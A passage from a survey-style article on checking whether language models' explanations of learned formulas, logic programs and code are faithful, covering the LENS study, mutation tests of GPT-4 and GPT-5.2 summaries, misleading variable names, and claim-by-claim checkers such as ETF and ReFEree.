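| i3 uses slack | No slack variable | Catches it | Has no sign to test |
| i4 balances waiting time, weight and remaining work | Waiting time hardly matters; six variables missing | Misses it | Has no direction to test |
| MWT − W puts idle machines first | Depends on the type of rule and which score wins | Misses it | Misses it, since MWT has a plus sign |
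| Queue length and queued work both count against a machine | They push the score in opposite directions | Misses it | Has no coefficients to read |
| JD discourages LOR | Can be false for the whole program | Misses it | Misses it |
| AO is a strong influence | Its range is probably tiny | Misses it | Misses it |
| MWR applies when resources are balanced | High LD means imbalance | Misses it | Catches it if the checker knows what LD measures |

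The chatbot's answer about proline and the flavour of wine would also pass, because every variable it named was in the formula and it didn't say in which direction any of them affected the result.

The name check is still worth running because it needs only the program's text and a list of what each variable means, and it catches the most obvious error in EvoSpeak's printed answer. The sign check is harder to use on evolved formulas, where a variable may occur several times inside divisions, minimums and maximums. As with the pixel data, a better test is to change an input, but here the test should compare decisions as well as scores. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that an input always has an effect in the same direction, but proving the claim for every allowed input requires an exact method such as a solver.

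## Explanations of learned logic programs, scored by models and tried on people (2025–2026)

Neither the wine chatbot study nor the EvoSpeak study tested whether readers could use the explanations. Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton did test this with LENS, their system for explaining logic programs, released in September 2025 and revised in January 2026. They had language models score the explanations, then gave three high-scoring ones to people who had puzzles to solve.

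A logic program is a set of facts and rules about how things are related. Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns the rules from examples. Cerna (2026), in *Inductive Logic Programming at Scale*, illustrates this with a family tree. The system starts with facts such as mom(a, b), which means that a is the mother of b. It also gets four pairs who are grandparent and grandchild, and one pair who are not. It then looks for rules that fit all five pairs, such as these:

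- parent(X, Y) if mom(X, Y)
- parent(X, Y) if dad(X, Y)
- grandparent(X, Y) if parent(X, Z) and parent(Z, Y)

The rules also apply to pairs that were not among the examples. In Cerna's family, for instance, e is the mother of f and f is the father of d, so e is a grandparent of d.

The facts mention only mothers and fathers, so "parent" is a helper relation. Some ILP systems can invent such helpers but give them labels like inv1 instead of meaningful names, so anyone explaining the program has to work out from the rules what inv1 means.

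### The learned strategy for finding a broken gate

The main puzzle is an electrical circuit with one broken gate, which leaves a lightbulb dark. A gate passes on power only if all its incoming cables carry power, and the bulb also needs power from all its cables. The player can add power at a test point. If the bulb lights up, the fault lies before that point; otherwise, it lies elsewhere. The aim is to choose a first test that lets the player find the fault in as few tests as possible.

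An ILP system called Hopper learned a strategy for this as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The strategy has four steps:

1. For a given test point, find every gate whose outgoing cables all eventually lead to that point. The Prolog name for this relation is exclusively_powers.
2. Put those gates in one group and all the other gates in a second group.
3. Count the gates in each group.
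4. Do this for every test point, and choose the one whose smaller group is largest.

One of the circuits given to Hopper has five gates. The battery feeds gates 1 and 2, which both feed gate 3. Gate 3 feeds gates 4 and 5, which both feed the bulb. Working through the steps by hand gives these groups:

| Test point | Gates that feed only this point | Other gates | Size of smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
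| After gate 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| After gate 2 | 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| After gate 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 2 |
| After gate 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1 |
| After gate 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |

The best first test is therefore after gate 3. The word "exclusively" matters because gate 3 feeds gate 5 as well as gate 4, so adding power after gate 4 cannot make up for a broken gate 3.

### How LENS writes an explanation, and why it hides names

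In LENS, two small coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B, first explain the learned Prolog program for a beginner. A stronger reasoning model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then merges their explanations into advice on how to solve the task. The reasoning model's prompt includes the explanations but not the program, so it cannot check them against the code.

Ai and colleagues ran LENS both with the original names and with anonymised ones. Anonymising replaces a name like exclusively_powers with a meaningless label without changing what the program computes. If the explanation gets worse, the model was relying on the name. If it stays correct, the model must have got the meaning from another source, such as the rules, a description of the puzzle or its memory of similar code.

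The effect of hiding names depends on the task. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), scores for summaries of single methods fell by about 9 to 12 points on average, and scores for summaries of whole classes fell further. GPT-4o's scores fell the most. But scores for summaries of competitive programming problems hardly changed. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models had to recognise which algorithm a piece of code implements, and random names lowered the share they recognised by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

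A lower score doesn't always mean a less faithful summary. When names were removed, the class summaries in *When Names Disappear* often became long, line-by-line accounts of the code, which can be true but explain little about its purpose. Misleading names are more harmful than missing ones because they can lead a model to a particular wrong answer, as *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found for code summaries.

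### What the judges scored highly

The scoring experiment compared 14 conditions, which varied the names, the background information and whether coding models were used. Three LLM judges, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, rated each explanation from 1 to 10. The first two also wrote explanations, so the group added o3-mini to reduce the risk of inflated scores for a model's own explanations. The judges gave 3,024 scores for the circuits, 2,349 for a game similar to noughts and crosses, and 783 for a sorting task.

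With either kind of name, the judges rated LENS's explanations above those of a reasoning model working directly from an anonymised program. They also rated explanations based on two coding models above those based on one. In the game and the sorting task, they rated LENS's explanations above hand-written templates from earlier research.

The templates are short sentences with gaps, such as "Item … is lighter than item …", which software fills by running the learned program, so they report the program's results accurately for each example. They had helped people in earlier trials, but the judges marked them down for lacking accessibility and educational value. The templates were also meant to appear next to a picture, and the judges' prompt had no place for one.

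The researchers then read the top-scoring quarter of the circuit explanations for each task. For the task of sorting gates into two groups, they found that some highly scored explanations ignored the circuit's structure, which they called a critical error. They instead chose one by DeepSeek R1 that they considered correct.

But the chosen explanation is also wrong, because it reverses the relation. In the program, a gate joins the first group if it powers only the test point, C. In DeepSeek R1's text, it joins if it "relies solely on C for power". Suppose the test point is after gate 1 in the five-gate circuit. No other gate relies solely on gate 1, since gate 2 is powered by the battery and gates 3, 4 and 5 also need gate 2. Under the text's rule, gates 2 to 5 therefore stay in the group that may be faulty whatever the test shows. But if the bulb lights up, gate 1 is the faulty one and the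 other four are fine.

DeepSeek R1 wrote this explanation from readings of the program that kept its original names. The name exclusively_powers shows that one thing powers another, but not which one supplies the power. A meaningful name can therefore make an incorrect explanation sound right.

The judges also disagreed about a wrong explanation that DeepSeek R1 wrote without LENS. It advised readers to follow one path from the battery to the bulb and choose the point that splits its gates most evenly. Each path in the five-gate circuit has three gates, so this rule rates the points after gate 1 and after gate 3 equally. But testing after gate 1 can leave four suspects, while testing after gate 3 leaves at most three. DeepSeek R1 scored the explanation 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored it 6 and o3-mini scored it 9.

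### Can a judge find a factual error?

The LENS scores were designed to measure more than faithfulness. Judges were instructed to give each explanation a single score based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt included a human-written answer for comparison, but not the program. An explanation could therefore make up for points lost to a false claim by being thorough.

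Model judges sometimes reward detail that the instructions forbid. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), GPT-4o gave a positive assessment of a code summary full of variable names and internal steps, although the task was to leave these out. Newer judges can have the same problem if the question is too broad. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored formulas and their explanations on four scales. One of these, readability, depends on whether an informed reader could restate the formula in a sentence, so a high score on it is not evidence that the explanation is true.

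A better approach is to ask the judge directly whether the text contradicts the code. The results of doing so are mixed:

- *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared five models with nine people on about 1,200 code summaries. GPT-4-turbo did best, but it still often misjudged their quality.
- Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had people label 12,500 code comments written by small models in five languages. LLM judges agreed with the labels more than any other automatic method did, but they failed to detect errors of meaning reliably.
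- *DocPrism* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, when asked to find mismatches between code and documentation, flagged 82–91% of functions from real projects. Many of the complaints were only that the documentation left out some detail.
- *HalluJudge* (2026) tested a system for finding code review comments that have no basis in the code. It reached an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses, at an average cost of less than one cent.

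The *DocPrism* result shows that a judge needs separate questions about false claims and omissions, because one that treats any omission as an error will reject nearly every summary.

The most favourable result comes from *Solver to System* (2026), in which models had to explain why a piece of scientific simulation code was faulty. An expert and an LLM judge separately marked whether each of 20 explanations contained an incorrect claim about the code. They agreed on 18, and in the other two only the judge reported an error. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

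Recent models also seem more likely to raise false alarms than to miss real faults when they review code itself. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The faults were in the code, not in a description of it, so these rates may not apply to explanations.

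Longer instructions do not reliably fix the problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more, or defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation.

Running the code can settle a disputed verdict. *CASCADE* (2026) describes a method that was documented as case-insensitive but was actually case-sensitive. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on this mismatch were unstable, but one test with the same word in upper and lower case would reveal it.

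### What happened when people read the explanations

Ai and colleagues wanted LENS to achieve "ultra-strong machine learning", in which people who read a system's explanations do measurably better on new problems than people who learn by themselves. This is possible in principle. In a 2018 trial, people failed to work out a relation from examples but applied it correctly once they had the definition an ILP system had learned.

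The researchers recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long, leaving 144. All of them practised on circuits and saw visual feedback on their answers. The 40 people in the self-learning group got nothing more. Another 62 read the LENS explanations and 42 read short explanations written by experts, and both of these groups also saw extra highlights in the feedback.

Participants then chose the first test in 15 new problems. Five again involved circuits, five involved finding a clog in water pipes, and five involved finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works in all three domains. Participants' scores depended on how much information the chosen test would provide, with the best available test worth 1.

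This scoring is fairly lenient, so small differences in understanding could be hard to detect. In the five-gate circuit, testing after gate 3 would score 1, but testing after any other gate would still score about 0.74.

The planned analysis found no significant difference between the three groups in any domain (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). The explanations could still have had an effect that the study missed. By a standard calculation, comparing groups of 40 and 62 people gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

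Ai and colleagues then looked at subgroups. Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, readers of the expert explanations did better on circuits than both the self-learners and the LENS readers. The differences were large, at about one standard deviation, and statistically significant (p = 0.046 and 0.038). In this subgroup, LENS readers did no better than self-learners.

These findings are a good reason to run another trial, but they are weak evidence that short expert explanations work:

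- The 56 people were spread over three groups, so there were only about 19 in each on average.
- The advantage in the other domains appeared only after further splits, and these point in different directions. For lists it was among people who read for longer, and for water pipes it was among people who read quickly, on the harder problems.
- The test problems came after the explanations. If the first of them decided who counted as a good starter, the explanations may have influenced who ended up in the subgroup.

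The group thinks the LENS texts were too long and complex, and that the judges failed to penalise this. That may be right, but the LENS texts differed from the expert ones in more than length. One of them reversed the relation between a gate and the test point, which could also have made its readers perform worse. A new trial could separate the two causes by comparing short and long explanations that are all correct.

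The judges' scores therefore didn't predict whether an explanation was true or useful. Even a true explanation may not help, since the expert explanations had no significant benefit across all participants. A reader who understands exclusively_powers perfectly still has to trace every cable correctly to predict which test the program will choose. The healthcare workers who used TalkToModel had an easier job, because the software ran the classifier for them.

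## Changing the code to see whether the summary changes (2026)

A mutation test checks one fact at a time, whereas the judges in the LENS experiment scored each explanation as a whole. Researchers have a model describe a program, then make one small change to what the program does and have the model describe it again. If the descriptions don't reflect the change, either one of them is false or both leave out the part that changed.

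Software testers check their tests by planting faults, called mutations, in working code and seeing whether the tests fail. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) mutate code to see whether the model's summary changes. They chose their mutations by hand to change the program's behaviour, unlike the random mutations in genetic programming.

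### How the test works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model receives the original program with the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English."
2. The researchers make one change. A statement mutation removes, repeats or moves a line. A value mutation changes a constant or a parameter. A decision mutation changes an arithmetic or logical operator, such as > to <.
3. The model explains the changed program in a fresh session, so it cannot see its first answer.
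4. A person reads the two explanations and decides whether they reveal the change.

Khatib and colleagues chose human readers over a method that regenerates code from the summary, because regeneration could add errors of its own.

GPT-4 passed one test and failed another on merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts both parts and merges them. The original code splits any list with more than one item. When the researchers changed the 1 to a 2, GPT-4 correctly wrote that the function checks for a length greater than 2. When they changed "greater than 1" to "less than 1", GPT-4 still wrote "greater than 1".

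### Two changes that GPT-4 missed

A heap stores a collection so that its smallest item always comes first. In one test program, the method get_min returns the first item, and the mutated version returns the last. For the heap [2, 5, 3, 9, 6], the original returns 2 and the mutated version returns 6. GPT-4 described both with the same sentence: "This method returns the smallest element in the heap". That is true of the mutated version only in special cases, such as a heap with one item.

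The second example comes from Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The program puts points that are already connected in the same group. Each point has a parent, and the root of a group is the point that is its own parent. The function find returns a point if that point is its own parent, and otherwise repeats the check on the point's parent. The mutation inverts the comparison, so find returns a point if it is *not* its own parent.

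Suppose that C's parent is B, B's parent is A, and A is its own parent:

| Call | Original | Mutated |
|---|---|---|
| find(A) | A | Calls itself on A until Python stops with an error |
| find(B) | A | B |
| find(C) | A | C |

The mutated find function calls itself only when a point is its own parent. Kruskal's algorithm normally starts with every point as its own parent, so the mutated program would crash on its first call to find. But GPT-4 wrote that if a point is not its own parent, "the function recursively calls itself until it finds the root".

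In both examples, GPT-4 described what the code was meant to do. Ordinary text inside a program can also lead it to do this. One program listed customers and the money in their wallets. The mutated version printed the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 still described a list of wallet balances.

### Results for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The study has 624 evaluations on 62 programs. The first 324 used 12 Python programs that GPT-4 had written and the researchers had edited, with 27 mutations of each. Two of the researchers judged every pair of summaries separately and agreed on 96.6%. GPT-4, in a version from November 2023, did much worse on complicated programs:

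| Type of program | Changes that showed in GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|
| One function | 76.5% |
| One class (data bundled with the functions that use it) | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes, with parts running at the same time | 17.3% |

The programs GPT-4 failed on were also longer, with a median of 116 lines, compared with 60 for those it passed on. The type of mutation and its position in the code made no significant difference.

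The other 300 evaluations used 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection that people wrote from scratch so that models were unlikely to have seen it in training. Each program received one mutation of each type. GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5.2 explained the same programs, and one researcher judged all the results:

| Type of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
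| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-5.2's improvement is large, but the setting was easy. Most of the 50 programs are single functions, and Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on the longer programs where GPT-4 did worst. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on one sample from each level of complexity and saw the same kinds of failure, though four samples are too few to estimate a failure rate.

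### Why the level of detail changes the score

A model can fail this test by making a false claim or by omitting something. The heap and the inverted comparison are false claims. Khatib and colleagues give an example of an omission from another mutation of find, in which the function reaches the root but no longer returns it. In both of its summaries, GPT-4 explained that a point that is its own parent is the root, but it never mentioned what the function returns. The researchers classed this as a lack of detail, which is arguable because most readers would expect a function that "finds the root" to return it.

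Counting omissions as failures makes sense if the reader needs to know about every change in behaviour. But it also makes a model's score depend on how much detail the prompt asks for. Suppose a program enlarges a table when it is 70% full, and a mutation raises the threshold to 80%. The summary "The table grows when it gets too full" is true of both versions but fails the test. "The table grows when it is more than 70% full" passes if the model updates the number.

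The prompt in the study did not specify a level of detail. Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, used two prompts for describing a function, one asking for its general goal and the other for its specific behaviour. In one example, a function turns text into a comment and adds a space unless the text starts with certain characters. The model's description left out which punctuation marks the function looks for, so it would be just as accurate if one mark were replaced with another.

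This makes the fall from 76.5% to 17.3% harder to interpret. A summary of a long program usually covers a smaller share of its lines, so omissions would increase even if the model never made a false claim. Khatib and colleagues describe both kinds of failure but don't report how many there were of each. Their figures therefore measure how often a reader could detect a change, not how often GPT-4 was wrong about the code.

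More detail helps people find errors. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, translated code into structured English using mostly fixed rules, keeping the order of steps and the flow of data. Two programmers then judged whether a reader could recognise each bug from the English alone. They judged this possible for 156 of 191 bugs in code by DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 in code by Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the other bugs involved details of Python, such as how a library function treats its arguments.

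A line-by-line translation of the code would pass nearly every mutation test, but it leaves the reader to work out what the program is for. A fair comparison between models therefore has to set the level of detail in advance, based on what the reader needs. It should also report false claims and omissions separately, because a more detailed prompt may reduce omissions but is less likely to correct false claims about what the code does.

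### Noticing a bug is not the same as describing it

GPT-5.2 missed 22 of the 150 changes: 12 statement mutations, 6 decision mutations and 4 value mutations. In more than 48% of the cases it passed, it described the code as wrong, using words such as "bug" or "will crash". Khatib and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised departures from a standard algorithm without working through the consequences. They add that both models' summaries often revealed a change but still described the code as if it worked as intended.

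In one test, the researchers changed merge sort to split the list at a third of its length instead of half. GPT-4 passed because it pointed out the 3 in the code and called it a mistake. But in the quoted remark, it still referred to "two halves" and did not explain the effect of the change. With this change, the usual version of merge sort would repeatedly split a two-item list into an empty list and the same two items, so the program would never finish.

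Other studies of code review also found that a model can reach the correct verdict but give a wrong explanation. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Claude 4.5 named the right type of bug in 75.2% of the faulty HumanEval programs that it correctly rejected, and in 57.9% of those from QuixBugs. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models also reject correct code, especially when the prompt asks them to explain and fix it. A mutation test should therefore also record how often the model reports a bug in the original program.

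Models can have similar trouble when they write code from unusual rules. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5* (2026) gave GPT-5-nano 1,500 altered versions of the rules for a data format used in cryptography. Its scripts ran on the first attempt for 1,442 versions, but only 262 scripts followed the altered rules correctly.

Unlike merge sort, evolved formulas and scheduling rules have no standard version. A model explaining one can't fall back on a familiar algorithm, but it also can't spot a change by noticing that the code looks wrong. GPT-5.2's 85.3% is therefore a poor guide to how well it would explain an evolved formula, and it could do better or worse.

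### Misleading names

The mutated heap method was still called get_min, so the example can't show whether GPT-4 relied on the name or on its knowledge of heaps. Renaming experiments, like the one that anonymised the logic programs for LENS, can help distinguish between the two.

The clearest example comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which investigated unexpected answers by language models. One answer was about a function called randomNum(max, min), which takes a random number that is at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. With max at 10 and min at 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives one from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B explained the steps correctly but then usually gave the range as 2 to 9, treating max as the upper limit.

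The researchers renamed the two parameters in several ways and collected 30 answers each time:

| Names of the two parameters | Answers that misstated the range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

With 30 answers per row, the small differences near the bottom could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last rows is far too large for chance to explain. The error depended mainly on having two names that together suggest a range. A comment in the code explaining what each parameter really did lowered the error rate only to 73%, and asking the model to look for bugs lowered it to 43%.

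Wrong names in code can mislead a model even when placeholders do not. In one experiment in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, models chose between a correct description of a program and a description of an unrelated program. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and also with placeholders such as var0, but only 76% of the time with names taken from the unrelated program. Changing a function's name harmed summaries more, on average, than changing the name of a parameter or a local variable. Warning models about altered names and showing them examples reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

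Names mattered much less when the surrounding code determined the answer. The same researchers tested this by asking three models for a variable's type, such as text or a whole number. Hiding the variable's name or giving it a false one changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and not always for the worse.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, found a similar pattern when small models predicted a program's output. For the two strongest models, uninformative names changed accuracy by no more than a point, while misleading names lowered it by 11 to 12 points. Misleading names lowered people's accuracy only from 40.5% to 38.0%.

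Missing names matter more when the model has to infer a program's purpose. In an example from *When Names Disappear*, GPT-4o identified a program as the game Minesweeper and explained how to win when it was given the original names. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game. Across the class-level tests, removing names lowered GPT-4o's average score from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, but DeepSeek V3's only from 87.7 to 76.7. Names are typically about two characters long in competitive programming code and eight in the class-level code, which helps explain why removing them made so little difference in the competitive programming tests.

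Giving a model the program's structure directly can make up for the loss of meaningful names. In *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025), replacing names with random ones lowered the summary score of a small fine-tuned model by 15.2%, but by only 0.3% when the model also received a graph of the code.

Newer models depend less on names. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected misleading names in readable code, but in deliberately scrambled code it often kept a wrong name beside a correct description. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 edited compiled programs using only their raw bits and succeeded in 491 of 500 runs. This shows that a late-2026 model can work out what code does with very little help from names, but because the task was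 editing, it doesn't show whether the model would ignore a misleading name when writing a summary.

### Applying the test to a formula

The same test works on a formula such as f = 2a − 0.5ab from the first section. Suppose a and b can each be anything from 0 to 6:

| Change | New formula | Output at a = 2, b = 6 | What the explanation should now report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2a − 0.5ab | −2 | Raising a raises the output when b is below 4 and lowers it when b is above 4 |
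| Flip a sign | 2a + 0.5ab | 10 | Raising a always raises the output, and by more when b is larger |
| Drop the interaction | 2a | 4 | b has no effect |
| Change 0.5 to 0.4 | 2a − 0.4ab | −0.8 | The effect of a reverses at 5 instead of 4 |

Reporting the result for each change separately is more informative than a single percentage, because the pattern of passes and failures shows how much detail an explanation contains. "The output depends on a and b" can reveal only the dropped interaction. "Raising b weakens the effect of a" can also reveal the flipped sign, but only an explanation that says where the effect reverses can reveal the new constant.

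The chatbot's answer about the wine formula would do badly on this test. With scaled colour at 0.4 and alcohol at 0.5, raising proline from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the original formula's output from 0.748 to 0.895. Replacing "proline − colour" with "colour − proline" makes the same increase in proline lower the output from 0.822 to 0.748. The chatbot's answer would fit both formulas equally well because it didn't say whether any input raises or lowers the output.

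Some changes to a formula should not change its explanation. In the wine formula, changing the inert constant −0.8216 to −0.5 does not affect the output, so an unchanged explanation should not count as a failure. Running the original and changed formulas on many allowed inputs first will catch most such cases. These changes can still serve as controls, along with renamed variables. If the explanation's meaning changes when only the names or an inert constant have changed, the model is reacting to the formula's appearance.

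For scheduling rules, the comparison should be between the decisions the rules make, not their scores or formulas. Doubling a rule's score changes the numbers but never the choice of job, so an explanation of which jobs go first should stay the same. Switching from "lowest score wins" to "highest score wins" leaves the formula unchanged but reverses every choice except ties, so the explanation should be reversed too.

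## Checking code summaries claim by claim (2024–2026)

A mutation test shows whether a model's summaries respond to a change in the code, but someone with one program and one summary needs to know which sentences are false. Claim-by-claim checking splits the summary into parts, links each part to the code it describes and judges each part separately. A false sentence then gets a bad verdict even if the paragraph is fluent, whereas the LENS judges gave each explanation a single score.

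### Tracing names from the summary to the code

In *ETF*, Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024) described an early system of this kind. One of their examples is a Java method called getJobID, which takes a job's name and always returns −1. IBM's Granite-20B described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job's ID.

ETF, short for Entity Tracing Framework, has four steps:

1. A parser lists the entities in the code, such as its classes, functions and variables.
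2. A language model lists the entities in the summary.
3. Software matches the two lists by comparing the text. If an entity is only in the summary, every sentence that mentions it is suspect.
4. For each matched entity, a model reads the code and all the sentences about that entity, and answers "correct", "incorrect" or "irrelevant".

The summary of getJobID mentions a variable called jobStatus, which doesn't exist, so step 3 would catch it. The false claim about looking up an ID uses real names, so it can't be caught until step 4. Step 3 is essentially the name check that exposed the claim about slack in EvoSpeak's rule i3. It can miss an entity if the summary writes its name differently, such as "prepared statement" for PreparedStatement.

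To test ETF, the group collected 411 summaries that seven models had written for open-source Java code. The largest model had 70 billion parameters. Eight Java experts checked 9,933 descriptions of entities in the summaries, which contained no planted errors. Only 303 of the descriptions were false, but they were spread across 130 summaries (32%).

With GPT-4o as the verifier, ETF reached an F1 score of 0.73 for deciding whether a summary contained a false description. GPT-4o scored only 0.28 when it was given the code and the whole summary and asked to list the errors. These scores average the F1 for faulty summaries and the F1 for sound ones, so calling every summary faulty would score 0.24 and calling every summary sound would score 0.41. GPT-4o's 0.28 therefore suggests that it flagged nearly every summary as faulty, much as GPT-4.1 did in *DocPrism*. For individual descriptions, ETF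 scored 0.61, while always answering "correct" would score 0.49. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models that wrote and checked the summaries are at least two years old.

Maharaj and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. They attributed 52% to complex code and most of the rest to gaps in the model's knowledge or misleading names. Comments also misled models. Llama 3 70B, for example, took the format of a string from a commented-out line. A list of causes is useful to people who train models, but annotators can only infer the causes from the model's output. Granite-20B probably relied on the name getJobID, but only a renaming experiment could confirm it.

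### Four kinds of inconsistency

Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, sort errors by what is wrong with the text, which annotators can see for themselves. They had Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, CodeLlama 7B and GPT-4o-mini summarise 100 Python and Java functions. Three people then marked the faults in the 300 summaries. At least two of them agreed on 384 faults:

| Kind of fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
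| Wrong name | 14% | Calling a function should_exclude when its name is should_remove |
| Wrong type | 15% | Describing a function's result as a string when it is a module |
| Wrong functionality | 35% | Describing a function as non-blocking when it waits for a command to finish |
| Irrelevant content | 33% | Explaining what UTC is in a summary of code that handles dates |
| Other, mostly repetition | 3% | |

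"Irrelevant content" covers two problems. The sentence about UTC is true but unnecessary, while other sentences in this category describe purposes or uses that nobody could verify from the code. The wine chatbot's remark about proline and flavour would belong in the second group, as would invented rationales. A separate verdict for claims that the code can neither confirm nor refute would be more informative. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) similarly prompts a model to keep claims that the bare source code supports, remove those that rely on documentation, and rewrite those that are only partly verifiable.

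Many lists of "code hallucinations" cover faults in the code that models write, not in their explanations of code. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), for example, categorizes faults in generated code, such as calls to library functions that don't exist.

### How ReFEree reaches its verdicts

ReFEree first parses the project's files, finds the functions, classes and variables that the code uses, and places their definitions before the code. For outside libraries, it uses their documentation. ETF's verifiers were given only one piece of code at a time, and often accepted false descriptions of functions defined elsewhere because the function names made the descriptions sound right.

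The software then splits the summary into sentences. A model, GPT-4.1-mini in the main experiments, checks each sentence four times, once for each of the first four kinds of fault. It outputs 1 if it finds no fault of that kind and 0 otherwise. The summary's score is the average of all these outputs.

A checker for formulas would need context too, such as the scale of the wine measurements or whether a scheduling rule favours the lowest or highest score.

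Bae and colleagues illustrate their method with a Python function called convert_to_idn. Some web addresses have hostnames with characters, such as the ü in "bücher", that are not in ASCII, the basic English character set. The function converts these hostnames to an ASCII form. It splits the address into parts and returns the address unchanged if the hostname is already in ASCII. Otherwise, it sets the port number aside, converts the hostname, puts the address back together and returns it.

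The summary has five sentences, shortened here:

| Sentence | What the code shows | Faults ReFEree found |
|---|---|---|
| It converts the hostname to an ASCII form | Correct for ordinary addresses | None |
| It splits the address with urlparse, then tries to encode the hostname in ASCII | Partly false: it uses urlsplit | All four kinds |
| If the hostname contains Unicode characters, it sets aside any port, converts the hostname and recombines the parts | Correct for ordinary addresses | None |
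| It returns a list of the address's components | False: it returns a single string | All four kinds |
| It is useful in web crawlers and for managing multilingual domains | The code cannot settle this | Irrelevant content |

ReFEree found 9 faults in 20 answers, so the score was 11/20, or 0.55. The human rating was 3 out of 5. ReFEree flagged all three problem sentences but was less successful at identifying what was wrong with them. The group's annotated copy of the summary marks only five faults. For example, the annotated copy marks the sentence about the list as wrong in type and functionality, but not in name.

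A verdict on a whole sentence also doesn't show which part is wrong. The second sentence wrongly names urlparse, but the code does try to encode the hostname. Splitting the sentence into two claims would make that clear.

Even the first sentence is false for some addresses. The function treats everything after the last colon in the host part of the address as the port number. If the address contains a username and password but no port, this "port" is the password and hostname, and the function returns them unconverted. The sentence describes what the function is for, and neither ReFEree nor the annotated copy marks it as false. Running the function on such an address would reveal the error.

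### Agreement with people

To compare ReFEree with other methods, the group built a benchmark of 2,055 summaries of functions from 125 open-source projects. ChatGPT wrote the summaries, with instructions to include at least one false sentence in each. It also proposed the labels, which three people then corrected. In 89.5% of cases, the corrected labels agreed with labels that people had produced without help from a model.

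ReFEree's scores agreed with the human ratings better than those of all 13 rival methods. The table gives the average of three correlation coefficients, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no relationship:

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| FActScore, which splits the text into small facts | 0.391 | 0.355 |
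| G-Eval, which scores the whole text | 0.400 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval with the project code | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree without the project code | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | 0.459 | 0.480 |

Checking sentence by sentence improved the overall score only a little. Without the project code, ReFEree was barely ahead of G-Eval in Python, and FActScore was behind G-Eval in both languages. In Java, giving G-Eval the project code brought it close to ReFEree. Separate verdicts are mainly useful for showing where the problem is, and averaging them loses much of that information. A ten-sentence summary with a single fault scores 39/40, or 0.975. A reader would learn more from a list of the failed sentences.

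The human labels are not perfect either. The group's main example of wrong functionality is a sentence stating that the code uses Python's inspect module to get a function's full argument specification. The sentence is correct, because the code calls getfullargspec, which does that.

### How often the checker is wrong

GPT-4.1-mini's individual verdicts matched the labels 93% of the time. Most of its mistakes were false alarms:

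| Kind of fault | False alarms, as a share of all verdicts | Missed faults, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Wrong type | 0.9% | 2.9% |
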